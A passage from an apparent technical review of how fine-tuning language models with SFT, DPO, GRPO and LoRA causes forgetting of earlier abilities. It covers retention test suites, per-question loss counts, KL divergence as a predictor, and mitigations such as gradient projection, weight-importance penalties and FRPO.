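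The prompt, chat template, sampling temperature, length limit and grader must all stay the same between the two rounds of testing. A simple way to check the testing software is to run it on a public model with published results. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, does this with models released by an earlier project and gets very similar scores to the published ones. It uses general tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only to check that the model has kept its abilities since SFT.

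### What to test for retention

Thede and colleagues built their test suite because most earlier studies of forgetting in language models had looked mainly at facts and task accuracy. The suite has about 19,300 test items drawn from 28 existing benchmarks, with only a subset taken from the large ones. They ran it on seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on legal or medical data. The SFT runs used 60,000 examples and the DPO runs 126,000 pairs, both mixed with general-purpose data. The main runs appear to have trained all the weights, since the settings list no adapter.

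They sort the tests into three groups:

- **What the model can do** when the prompt is good. This covers facts, mathematics, code, reasoning, use of a supplied text, and whether those abilities survive a reworded question, an unfamiliar subject or another language.
- **What the model does by default.** Here the tests measure whether it refuses unsafe requests, whether it answers harmless ones, how much ground its answers cover, and how long and how heavily formatted they are.
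- **How the model carries out instructions.** These tests cover explicit constraints, valid JSON (a structured text format that software can read), calls to outside tools, long documents, citations, and instructions from earlier in a conversation.

Several tests are small changes to existing ones, which a team could copy with little work. To test robustness to wording, Thede and colleagues had another model rephrase questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. To test formatting, they asked for the answers to the same questions in JSON. They also cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question, and checked how the model responded.

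A worse score in the second group is not always a loss. Shorter answers may suit a law firm, and a model may be right not to answer a prompt that contains no question. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this but still count such changes as forgetting in their averages. A team should decide in advance whether a higher or lower score on a measure is worse for its users, or leave that measure out of its average.

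One test can't replace the others. Thede and colleagues compared how each pair of measures changed across all their runs, and 67% of the pairs had a correlation weaker than 0.3. The exceptions were answer length, formatting and consistency over several turns, which tended to change together, so a team with a tight budget could test fewer of these.

### How much the models changed

Thede and colleagues report each result as a percentage of the starting model's score. Under this measure, a fall from 80 to 75 is a loss of 6%, but a fall from 40 to 35 is a loss of 12.5%, so models that start with high scores look more stable. Averaged over the suite, the changes were:

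| Training | Average change | Models |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2.4% | All seven |
| SFT | −12.7% | All seven |
| GRPO | about −4% | Three, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on legal data |

The main DPO runs used a fifth of the SFT learning rate, which could have explained the gap. But when Thede and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate, number of examples and mix of subjects, DPO still lost only 2.7% on average. Plain DPO might not do as well. The settings include a weight of 0.2 for a term called RPO, which in common training software adds an SFT loss on the chosen answers. This loss counteracts the drop in those answers' probability that plain DPO allows.

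The averages hide large losses on individual tests. DPO largely preserved factual knowledge, but scores on the multilingual tests fell by about 9%, and Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7%. After SFT, Llama's multilingual score fell by 29%. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, but lost 16.4% on the multilingual tests. A team that ran only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed that loss.

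SFT's 12.7% is also an average of different kinds of change. Gemma's answers became 39% shorter by the suite's measure of length, while its knowledge score fell by 11%. Someone who cares only about knowledge can use the 11% figure and ignore the average.

GRPO mostly preserved knowledge and default behaviour, but the Llama model lost more of its ability to follow instructions and produce valid formats. The experiment was small and used a single reward model for legal answers, but the result is a reason to include a format test in any reward-optimisation run, particularly if the reward doesn't depend on format.

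Results from one model are a poor guide to another. Qwen kept its knowledge and reasoning better than Llama and Gemma did, yet it was vulnerable on the multilingual tests, where Gemma barely changed. Larger models did not reliably forget less. Size had its clearest effect on citations, where smaller models lost more, mainly by citing the wrong source.

### DPO after SFT, and attempts to reduce the losses

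Applying DPO after SFT restored some of the performance lost during SFT. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the original model's after SFT, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. The completeness of its answers went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above. About 60% of the preference pairs were general-purpose, which may have helped. Thede and colleagues warn that a recovered score could come from padding or rigid answer patterns, so a team that sees one should read some of the answers before trusting it.

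They also tried three common remedies, and the target test was essential for judging them. When LoRA adapters were trained with SFT on legal data, a lower rank reduced forgetting but also the gain on legal tasks. Lowering the learning rate also reduced both at ranks 8, 16 and 32. These experiments did not cover adapters trained on preferences or rewards.

Merging, which blends the trained weights with the starting weights, followed the same pattern after both SFT and DPO. With every blending method, giving the trained weights a larger share improved results on legal tasks and worsened them elsewhere. If the tests had measured only retention, the lowest rank and the blend closest to the starting weights would have looked best.

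Replay gave mixed results. When Thede and colleagues removed the general-purpose data from the legal mixtures, some abilities got worse and others improved, in both SFT and DPO. Replacing the legal mixture with general-purpose data was no more reliable. Replay aimed at a particular ability might still help. The general SFT data covered knowledge, code, reasoning, news and chat, but no other languages appear in the paper's description of it, although the multilingual tests showed some of the largest losses.

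### Counting the answers that change

An average can hide losses within a single test as well as between tests. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before preference training and 78 afterwards. That drop of two could mean that the model now gets 12 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 10 right that it used to get wrong. The 10 gains don't help a user who relied on the 12 lost answers.

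Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the two models question by question and report the answers lost and gained separately. Here the model lost correct answers on 12% of all the questions and gained them on 10%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) counts losses only among the questions the earlier model got right, which gives 12 out of 80, or 15%. Both calculations require the individual answers, so the team has to save those as well as the final scores.

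Some of the 12 may have been lucky guesses that ran out of luck. If a model scores a before training and b afterwards, and guesses at random when it doesn't know, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost through luck as

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first part is the share of questions that the model originally got right by guessing, and the second is the share that it gets wrong after training. In the example, their product is 0.20/3 × 0.22 = 0.015, or about 1.5 questions out of 100. The corrected loss is about 10.5 questions, and the corrected gain is likewise about 8.5. (For a fall from 80% to 70% with no gains, the formula gives a corrected loss of 8%, although the paper gives about 6%.) The correction matters more when questions have fewer options. If a model guessed at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, it would appear to lose 25% of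 the answers.

The formula assumes that the model either always answers a question correctly or picks evenly among the options, but real models are often somewhere in between. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, it will be right on one attempt and wrong on the next 21% of the time, even with no training in between. Harmon and colleagues sampled their answers with some randomness, so some of the losses they measured may come from this variation. A team can measure the effect by running the starting model twice and counting how many answers change. Thede and colleagues avoided most of it by always taking the model's most likely next token.

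The method revealed large changes in released models. Between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 14B, 8.0% of all questions went from right to wrong and 8.9% from wrong to right, so the overall score hardly moved. On a group of knowledge questions, however, 23.4% went from right to wrong and only 5.1% from wrong to right. In mathematics, the figures were 6.2% and 17.8%. Turning a pretrained model into a finished assistant is a much larger step than most adapter runs.

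Averaging over repeated training runs can hide losses in a similar way. Suppose one run lowers the model's translation score by 10 points and leaves mathematics unchanged, while a second run with a different random seed does the opposite. The average loss is 5 points in each ability, but whichever model the team releases will have lost 10 points in one of them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* avoids this by finding the worst loss in each run before averaging.

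### When the answer is in the wrong form

A model can answer correctly and still get no credit if the grader doesn't recognise the form of its answer. Yang and colleagues saw this after preference optimisation that trained all the weights. Some models wrote out the content of an option instead of naming the option, and others replied, "Sorry, I don't know." The paper attributes this to models forgetting the task's format and to weaker understanding of the questions.

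One of their tests, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 74.2% before the chat training and 73.0% after DPO. After three other preference methods, it was 44.5% (KTO), 33.6% (SimPO) and 25.3% (R-DPO). A model that had forgotten every fact and guessed would still get about half the questions right, so missing knowledge can't fully explain a score of 25.3%. The model must have either leaned heavily towards the wrong answer or often given something other than a plain yes or no.

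Reward optimisation can cause the same problem. Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers trained with GRPO, with the mathematics model it started from. After the correction for guessing, they estimated that the earlier model knew the answers to 50.1% of the test questions. Answers to 21.4% of the test questions went from right to wrong, which is over two-fifths of what the earlier model knew. When they read the outputs, they found that the trained model often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Other models in their study, trained to reason about code, answered with a number when the test asked for the letter beside it.

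The starting model may also fail to write answers that it would choose from a list. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports a test in which OLMo 2 1B got 54 of 422 facts wrong before any further training. For 47 of those, it ranked the correct answer above every other answer, but a continuation that wasn't an answer ranked even higher. Its accuracy was 87% when it wrote the answers and would have been 98% if it had chosen them from a list. Recall of these facts rose at first during training on new ones, so a better score doesn't always mean new knowledge.

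A team can check for format failures by recording both whether the grader could read each answer and whether the answer was correct. Suppose the grader can read 98% of the starting model's answers, and 80% of those are correct, for a score of 78%. After training, it can read only 60%, and 80% of those are still correct, so the score drops to 48%. The unchanged 80% suggests that the format has failed, but the model may have kept the format only on easy questions. The team should therefore have a person or another model grade the content of the unreadable answers. Thede and colleagues do this in their multiple-choice tests, where a judge model compares the answer with the correct one if the software can't find a letter.

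If the regraded answers are still wrong, the team can ask again with a stricter prompt. Harmon and colleagues tell the model to end with a line containing only "Answer:" and a letter. The team can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option instead of having it write an answer, which avoids both formatting problems and "I don't know" responses. If a skill still seems to be missing, the team can retrain the model briefly on that skill and test it on held-out questions. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* did this with half of the old data, after accuracy on the old task had fallen from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 supervised updates.

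A format failure still matters if other software has to read the output. It may also be an early stage of more serious forgetting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that small models, trained by supervised learning on an artificial grammar, quickly stopped producing sentences that the new data left out. Their underlying competence in the grammar deteriorated only after much longer training.

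### A small test set

Consider a team that wants people to prefer its model's chat answers, and needs the model to keep translating French, writing code and returning JSON. It might use the following tests, several of them at the sizes that Thede and colleagues chose:

| Test | What a worse result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Target: 300 unused prompts like those in the preference data, with a blind comparison against the starting model and a record of answer length | The training has not worked. If the win rate rises only with length, the model may just be writing more. |
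| 500 French sentences to translate into English, and 500 the other way | The model translates less well, or chats about the text instead of translating it. |
| 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, graded once by letter and once by content | Lost knowledge if both scores fall, and a format failure if only the first does. |
| 500 GSM8K problems, once with a free answer and once in JSON | Weaker mathematics if both fall, and broken formatting if only the JSON version does. |
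| 500 school mathematics problems in ten languages, from the MGSM benchmark | Damage to other languages, if the English problems hold steady. |
| 591 short programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, which the team runs against their unit tests | The code no longer works, or the model wraps it in text that the software can't run. |
| 541 IFEval prompts with explicit constraints, such as a word limit | The model follows instructions less reliably. |
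| 200 unsafe requests from HarmBench and 200 harmless requests that sound similar | Weaker refusals on the first set, or needless refusals on the second. |
| 300 unused examples from the team's own SFT data | The model has lost what SFT taught it, even if the public tests show no change. |

The team should run every chosen test on the starting model, save the answers, and replace any test the model already fails. The team can then write down the largest drop it would accept on each test, allowing for sampling error. If the French translation score later drops, the team can compare the new answers with the saved ones to see whether the translations got worse or the model stopped translating.

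## Choosing the objective and its tie to the starting model

Once the tests are ready, the team chooses an objective and decides how tightly to hold the model to its starting point. Some objectives move a model much further than others to reach the same target score, and larger moves usually make it lose more of its existing abilities.

### Where each objective stops pushing

Reward optimisation can only change how often the model gives answers it already produces. DPO trains the model on the answers in its dataset, however unlikely the model was to write them.

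Reference-free preference methods also work from a file, but they leave the reference model out of the loss. One of them is SimPO (simple preference optimisation). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested a version with this loss on each pair:

−log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) − 1 )

DPO's loss depends on how much the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities has changed since training began, while SimPO's depends only on the current gap. Suppose the starting model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. SimPO's push falls to a tenth of its full strength only when the chosen answer leads by 3.2, so the gap has to change by about 23. If the chosen answer already led by 20, SimPO would hardly push at all. With β = 0.1, DPO's push falls to a tenth of its initial strength after the gap has changed by 29, regardless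 of the starting gap.

Without a reference model, how far training moves the model from its starting point depends on how badly the starting model ranks the preference pairs, so the move isn't necessarily larger. Saving memory is a weak reason to drop the reference model in a LoRA run, because the trainer can usually recover it by switching the adapter off.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

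Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, one task at a time. On each task they compared SFT with GRPO, using a GRPO reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They appear to have trained all the weights, since their settings list no adapter. They trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six general tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HellaSwag.

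GRPO improved on the new tasks with almost no loss on the general tests. SFT reached similar accuracy only with a large loss of general ability, which was steepest in mathematics. Increasing model size didn't remove this trade-off. Shenfeld and colleagues found it in Qwen models with both 7 and 14 billion parameters when they trained them on the chemistry questions with SFT.

They then looked for a measurement that would predict how much a run had forgotten. This took more runs than were practical with language models, so they used a small network that recognised items of clothing and judged whether handwritten digits were even or odd. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing, collecting about 500 results per method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks on the digit images. A quadratic curve in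 KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted SFT and reward optimisation. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

This divergence averages over the starting model's answers, so it grows large when training has nearly eliminated answers that model often gave. The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's answers instead, and it did almost as well in the digit experiments, at 93%. A team can compute either from its training prompts, without the old data.

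GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap: it trains on the model's own answers, and it pushes wrong answers down. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Wrong answers pushed down too |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it currently is | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

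1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew at every step. It behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. At the same accuracy, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which both train on the model's own answers, kept more general ability and changed the model less than SFT and SimPO did. Whether a method used negative examples made little difference.

Training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to where it started. For example, the starting model might solve a problem by a common method 60% of the time, by a rarer one 10% of the time, and get it wrong the other 30%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 85.7% for the common method and 14.3% for the rarer one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the starting model of any that is always correct. Here the divergence is −log 0.7 = 0.36.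 Copying an outside expert who always uses the rarer method would also make the model always correct, but with a divergence of −log 0.1 = 2.3.

They also prove that reward optimisation converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model, under conditions that real networks don't meet. Ordinary gradient steps can depart from that solution, as in the earlier example with these two methods. The evidence that closeness reduces forgetting is stronger. The researchers built digit labels that were as close to the starting network's own predictions as correct labels could be, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reward optimisation did.

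### One peak or several

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again apparently training all the weights. They trained the models on instruction following, MMLU, or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Besides GRPO, they tried REINFORCE, an older reward method that weights each answer by its raw reward. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points, with a negative loss meaning an improvement.

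| Model and target task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
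| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These results are surprising because standard theory suggests that reward optimisation should cause more forgetting than SFT. Both reduce a KL divergence between the model and an ideal target distribution, but in opposite directions. SFT averages over the target's answers and heavily penalises the model for making any of them unlikely, so the model spreads out to cover them all. Reward optimisation averages over the model's own answers, so the model can settle on one cluster of good answers and ignore the rest.

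Chen and colleagues explain the puzzle with a simulation in which bell curves represent distributions over answers. The target has a large peak for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. They first modelled the language model as a single bell curve centred on the old peak, so it could reach the new peak only by leaving the old one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under SFT and 0.70 under reward optimisation, as the theory predicts.

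The result reversed when Chen and colleagues gave the model two peaks, a large one near the old knowledge and a smaller one partway to the new task. Reward optimisation moved the small peak to the new task and left the large one almost unchanged. SFT moved probability from the large peak to cover the new answers, and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model surely has many peaks, so they regard the two-peaked model as the closer match. When they started the small peak further from the new task in later runs, reward optimisation also began to cause forgetting.

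The simulation is useful for intuition, but it has no prompts, so old and new knowledge compete as answers to a single question. A language model translates and chats in response to different prompts, and the bell curves can't show how training on one task disturbs the other.

Chen and colleagues found that SFT still caused severe forgetting when it used correct answers that the starting model had written before training. With MMLU as the target task, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when it learned from the larger model's answers. Having the model write new answers at the start of every epoch worked much better. In tests on two Qwen models, this matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting.

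Chen and colleagues also dispute how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their runs with the two smallest models, the correlation was only 0.52. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing. After SFT on its own answers to MMLU questions, it had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. A team can reasonably use KL divergence to compare runs on the same prompts, but a limit that works for one task may be useless for another.

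### Why SimPO forgot like SFT and DPO did not

SimPO moved the model about as far from its starting point as SFT did, yet *CapTrack* found that DPO forgot far less than SFT. SimPO and DPO both learn from a fixed set of preference pairs, so something else must explain the different results.

A model can forget badly under DPO even though the objective includes a reference model. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DPO with β = 0.2 to train all the weights of two chat models on the same 10,000 pairs, each with a refusal as the chosen answer and an unsafe answer as the rejected one. Llama 3.1 8B's score on IFEval fell from 67.3 to 41.2 under DPO, compared with 57.1 after SFT on the refusals. Qwen 2.5 7B forgot less under DPO than under SFT, with its score falling from 64.3 to 63.2 after DPO and to 57.3 after SFT.

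The learning rate doesn't fully explain these differences either. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges, 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SimPO and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO, so the rate can't easily explain why SimPO moved the model further. The DPO run that hurt Llama used 0.000001, a tenth of the lowest SimPO rate. In *CapTrack*, DPO still caused only mild forgetting when Thede and colleagues raised its learning rate to match SFT's.

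The source of the answers is a better explanation, though none of these studies tested it directly on preference pairs. In the SimPO run, both answers in each pair came from other models. Isolating the effect of the source would require rerunning SimPO on pairs the model had just written itself. Answers sampled once from the starting model may not be enough. They did not prevent forgetting under SFT in *Retaining by Doing*, and they did not preserve refusals in Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment.

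The *CapTrack* recipe also included general-purpose pairs and, apparently, an SFT loss on the chosen answers, whereas every pair in Sun and colleagues' data taught the model to refuse. The studies also differ in how they compare methods. Shenfeld and colleagues compare runs at equal accuracy on the new task, while Thede and colleagues compare fixed recipes. The mild forgetting under DPO in *CapTrack* probably depends on the whole recipe, so a team that copies only the loss function may not get the same result.

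Reward optimisation retained the most in these experiments, but the rewards were ones that a program could check. InstructGPT's PPO run, which used a learned reward model, forgot a good deal despite its KL penalty. GRPO is a good choice for a team with a reliable checker and enough compute to generate answers throughout training. If a team has only a file of other people's preferences, DPO is workable but needs close testing. A team with a good way of ranking answers can combine the two approaches by having the model write new answers each epoch and building fresh preference pairs from them. The SFT results suggest that this would help, but they don't prove it for DPO.

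### Setting β and the KL coefficient

In DPO, β controls how far training separates the preferred and rejected answers before its push weakens. The push falls to a tenth of its initial strength once the log-probability gap between the answers has widened by 2.94/β, or 29 for β = 0.1, 15 for β = 0.2 and 6 for β = 0.5. A higher β makes the push stronger at first, but it fades sooner.

In reward optimisation, the KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the starting model. At β = 0.05, a gain of 1 in reward offsets 20 units of divergence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The objective is then maximised by multiplying the starting model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). A model that starts at 50% correct would end at 73% with β = 1 and at 88% with β = 0.5. With β = 0.05 it would make essentially no mistakes, so the penalty hardly limits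 where training ends up. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that forgetting was similar with a coefficient of 0.05 and with none, except for Llama on instruction following.

The right value of β depends on the scale of the reward. If a team multiplies all its rewards by ten, it has to multiply β by ten to keep the same balance. Standard GRPO is an exception because it divides each reward by the spread within its group, so a change of scale cancels out. In either case, a team could make short runs at three or four values of β, each about three times the last, record the target score, the divergence and the retention scores, and then keep the largest β that still reaches the target.

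In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model on school mathematics, both with LoRA and with all weights trainable. All the models had already been trained for safety with GRPO. A reward model's score for helpfulness fell as the divergence grew and nearly collapsed around 0.3 per token. That level is a sign of serious trouble rather than a target, and the evidence comes from supervised training. The figures in *Retaining by Doing* are so large that they are probably totals for whole answers. For comparison, 0.3 per token adds up to 60 over a 200-token answer.

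Neither setting protects prompts that are missing from the data. Divergence on the training prompts predicts forgetting elsewhere across runs in which it reflects how much the model has changed overall. A KL penalty on those prompts weakens this relationship because it favours changes that don't show up there, some of which may damage French. A team that cares about French could add French prompts to the KL term. This would need extra computation but no reference translations, since the term uses only the two models' probabilities.

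### Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answer

DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, the effect known as likelihood displacement. A common remedy adds an SFT loss with a weight γ:

L = L_DPO − γ log π_θ(y_w|x)

In the earlier gradient example, the chosen answer's gradient had length 1, the rejected answer's had length 3, and their dot product was 1.5. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO changes the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.05 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.025 units. The SFT term adds γ × 1, so any γ above 0.025 makes the chosen answer more likely. With γ = 0.2, the change is +0.175. But the SFT term also slows learning of the preference. The margin between the answers grows by 0.25 units per step, compared with 0.35 under plain DPO.

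The SFT loss added to DPO can be much weaker than its weight suggests. DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. If the trainer averages the SFT loss over those tokens, a weight of 0.2 on a 200-token answer is equivalent to a weight of 0.001 on a summed loss, which is far too small to stop the chosen answers' log-probability from falling. The simplest check is to plot that log-probability during training.

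The gradient from the SFT term doesn't fade as the margin grows, as DPO's does, so the SFT term can dominate late in a run. If other models wrote the chosen answers, training then becomes the kind of SFT that moved models furthest in *RL's Razor*. The term is safer when the model wrote the chosen answers itself. Like β, it applies only to the training prompts.

### Penalising changes to important weights

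A more direct approach is to find out which weights the old abilities depend on and make those expensive to change. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, do this for adapters with a method called LaLoRA. The training loss becomes

L_new(θ) + λ Σ D_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ_i⁰ is the starting value of adapter weight i, D_i is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To get D_i, the trainer runs a few examples of old data through the model before training, takes the gradient of the correct text's log-probability with respect to each weight, squares it and adds up the results. A large D_i means that even a small change to that weight would alter the model's predictions on the old data.

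Sliwa and colleagues tested this only with supervised training. They trained rank-16 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics and measured forgetting on three common-sense tests. Plain LoRA scored 60.9% on common sense and 24.8% on mathematics. With λ = 10,000, the scores were 65.2% and 25.8%. A penalty that treated all weights alike also kept the common-sense score up, at 65.7%, but lowered mathematics to 18.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting raised common sense from 61.6% to 70.6% and mathematics from 34.9% to 40.9%.

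Estimating the importances from a single batch of four examples took less than a second for each of the three datasets, and the penalty added only 0.006 seconds to a training step of about 0.8 seconds. The team still has to tune λ.

Part of the gain may be due to the baseline's aggressive training settings. The 3B runs lasted 15 epochs at a high learning rate, and gentler training would have caused less forgetting, leaving less to recover. The importances were also computed from the same three datasets used to measure forgetting, although those computed from WinoGrande alone reduced forgetting on all three.

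LoRA's B matrix is zero at the start, so changing A alone can't affect the output, and every weight in A gets an importance of exactly zero. This matches the published count of 2,752,512 weights with zero importance, which is exactly the number of entries in A for this model and rank. The penalty therefore acts only on B, and it pulls hardest towards zero on the weights that most affect the model's output on the old data. If a team kept training an existing SFT adapter, B would not start at zero, and A would get nonzero importances too.

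A team could add the same penalty to a DPO or GRPO loss and estimate the importance of each weight from its own SFT examples. It is not known whether the penalty would work as well with those losses. In the digit experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, weight changes scaled by a similar measure of importance explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did.

### Removing the part of the gradient that conflicts

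Sun and colleagues tackle conflicts between gradients directly, by removing the overlap before each step. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), computes one gradient on a small set of examples for each ability it should protect. It turns these into perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix U. If g is the gradient of the safety objective, the trainer uses

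g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Suppose there are two weights, the old ability's gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so a normal step would harm the old ability. The projection leaves (0, 4), which to a first approximation doesn't affect the old ability. It would also leave (0, 4) if the safety gradient were (3, 4), so the projection also removes overlap that would have helped. With other gradients, an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, can make the projected step no longer exactly perpendicular to the old ability's gradient.

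Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness and truthfulness, with 200 examples of each, and recomputed the directions every 5 steps in DPO. They tested SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO, on the two chat models described above, and trained all the weights. These are the DPO results for Llama:

| Test | Starting model | DPO | DPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, instruction following | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
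| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.1 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| StrongREJECT, resistance to jailbreaks | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 |

The projection recovered most of the lost ability, but it also removed about a quarter of the gain in jailbreak resistance. On Qwen, where plain DPO had done little damage, the projection left IFEval and MMLU scores about the same and raised the StrongREJECT score from 63.6 to 72.6.

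The paper's headline figure, an average gain over the starting model, needs more caution. It averages percentage changes across ten tests, so tests with low starting scores dominate. For Llama with DPO and projection, two tests that started at 15.8 and 1.9 account for over four-fifths of the 24.9% average.

In the SFT runs, projection raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while training with 10,000 general-purpose examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection probably adds more time in DPO than in SFT, because Sun and colleagues refreshed the directions only every 30 steps in SFT. The refreshing seems necessary, since when they computed the directions just once, Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.5, no better than without the method.

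The choice of examples also affects which abilities the model keeps. Protecting only helpfulness left that SimpleQA score at 1.9, while protecting truthfulness as well raised it to 3.4. An ability that no example covers gets no deliberate protection, so a team worried about losing French would need to include some French examples.

Projection would need much less storage with adapters. At two bytes per number, two directions take about 32 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 80 megabytes for an adapter with 20 million weights. However, Sun and colleagues only compared projection with LoRA and did not combine the two.

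### Preparing a model for later training

FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation) works at the other end of the problem. Sabbaghi and colleagues change the reward stage so that later training does less damage to what that stage taught. They imagine an opponent who may alter the finished model in any way, provided the average KL divergence stays within a budget ρ, and they maximise the reward that survives the worst such change. For each prompt, this amounts to replacing the average reward with

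−λ log E[ exp( −r(x, y)/λ ) ]

and keeping the usual KL penalty. Here E averages over the model's answers, and a smaller λ gives more weight to bad ones. Suppose one model always earns 0.8 on a prompt, and another earns 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal. With λ = 0.2, the steady model still scores 0.8 but the erratic one scores only 0.32, because a small shift towards its bad answers would cost it a lot. With λ = 10 the erratic model scores 0.79, and as λ grows further the method turns into ordinary GRPO.

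A good value for λ is roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). In the safety experiments, the standard deviation was about 0.07 and the divergence after later training, ρ, ranged from 0.02 to 0.3 per token, which gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35. The researchers used 0.2. FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO because it reuses the same groups of answers.

The largest gain came in mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with GRPO or FRPO, and both versions reached 73.0% on the MATH500 test. They then trained each on 25,000 coding examples, using SFT and a rank-16 adapter. The mathematics score fell to 42.3% for the GRPO version and 64.5% for the FRPO version with λ = 2. The two versions scored about the same on a programming test, at 62.5% and 62.4%. FRPO's mathematics score depended heavily on λ, reaching only 44.5% with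 λ = 10 and 53.6% with λ = 0.5.

FRPO models also kept more of their safety training after SFT on general instructions or school mathematics, and after further reward optimisation for helpfulness. But the method protects only what its reward measures, so it gives no special protection to translation or coding skills that the model learned before the reward stage. It suits a team that runs a reward stage and expects someone to train the model again afterwards. A team that starts from someone else's finished model can't apply it retroactively.

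## Setting up the adapter, and whether LoRA itself prevents forgetting

Besides the objective, a team has to choose the adapter's rank and which layers it covers, and decide what to do with any adapter left over from SFT. The evidence that LoRA protects old abilities by itself is weaker than many teams assume. They expect this protection because LoRA trains so few weights.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

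*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in supervised training. LoRA lost less of what the model already knew, but it also learned less of the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) object in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that the comparison used only one learning rate for each method, the one at which it learned best. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, so a fair test has to compare runs that learned the same amount.

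The difference matters because forgetting and learning grow at different speeds. For a small change Δθ to the weights, Liu and colleagues approximate the rise in the old loss as

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H is the curvature of the old loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. There is no slope term because pretraining ends near a minimum of the old loss, where the slope is close to zero. Forgetting therefore grows with the square of the change, while learning at first grows in proportion to it.

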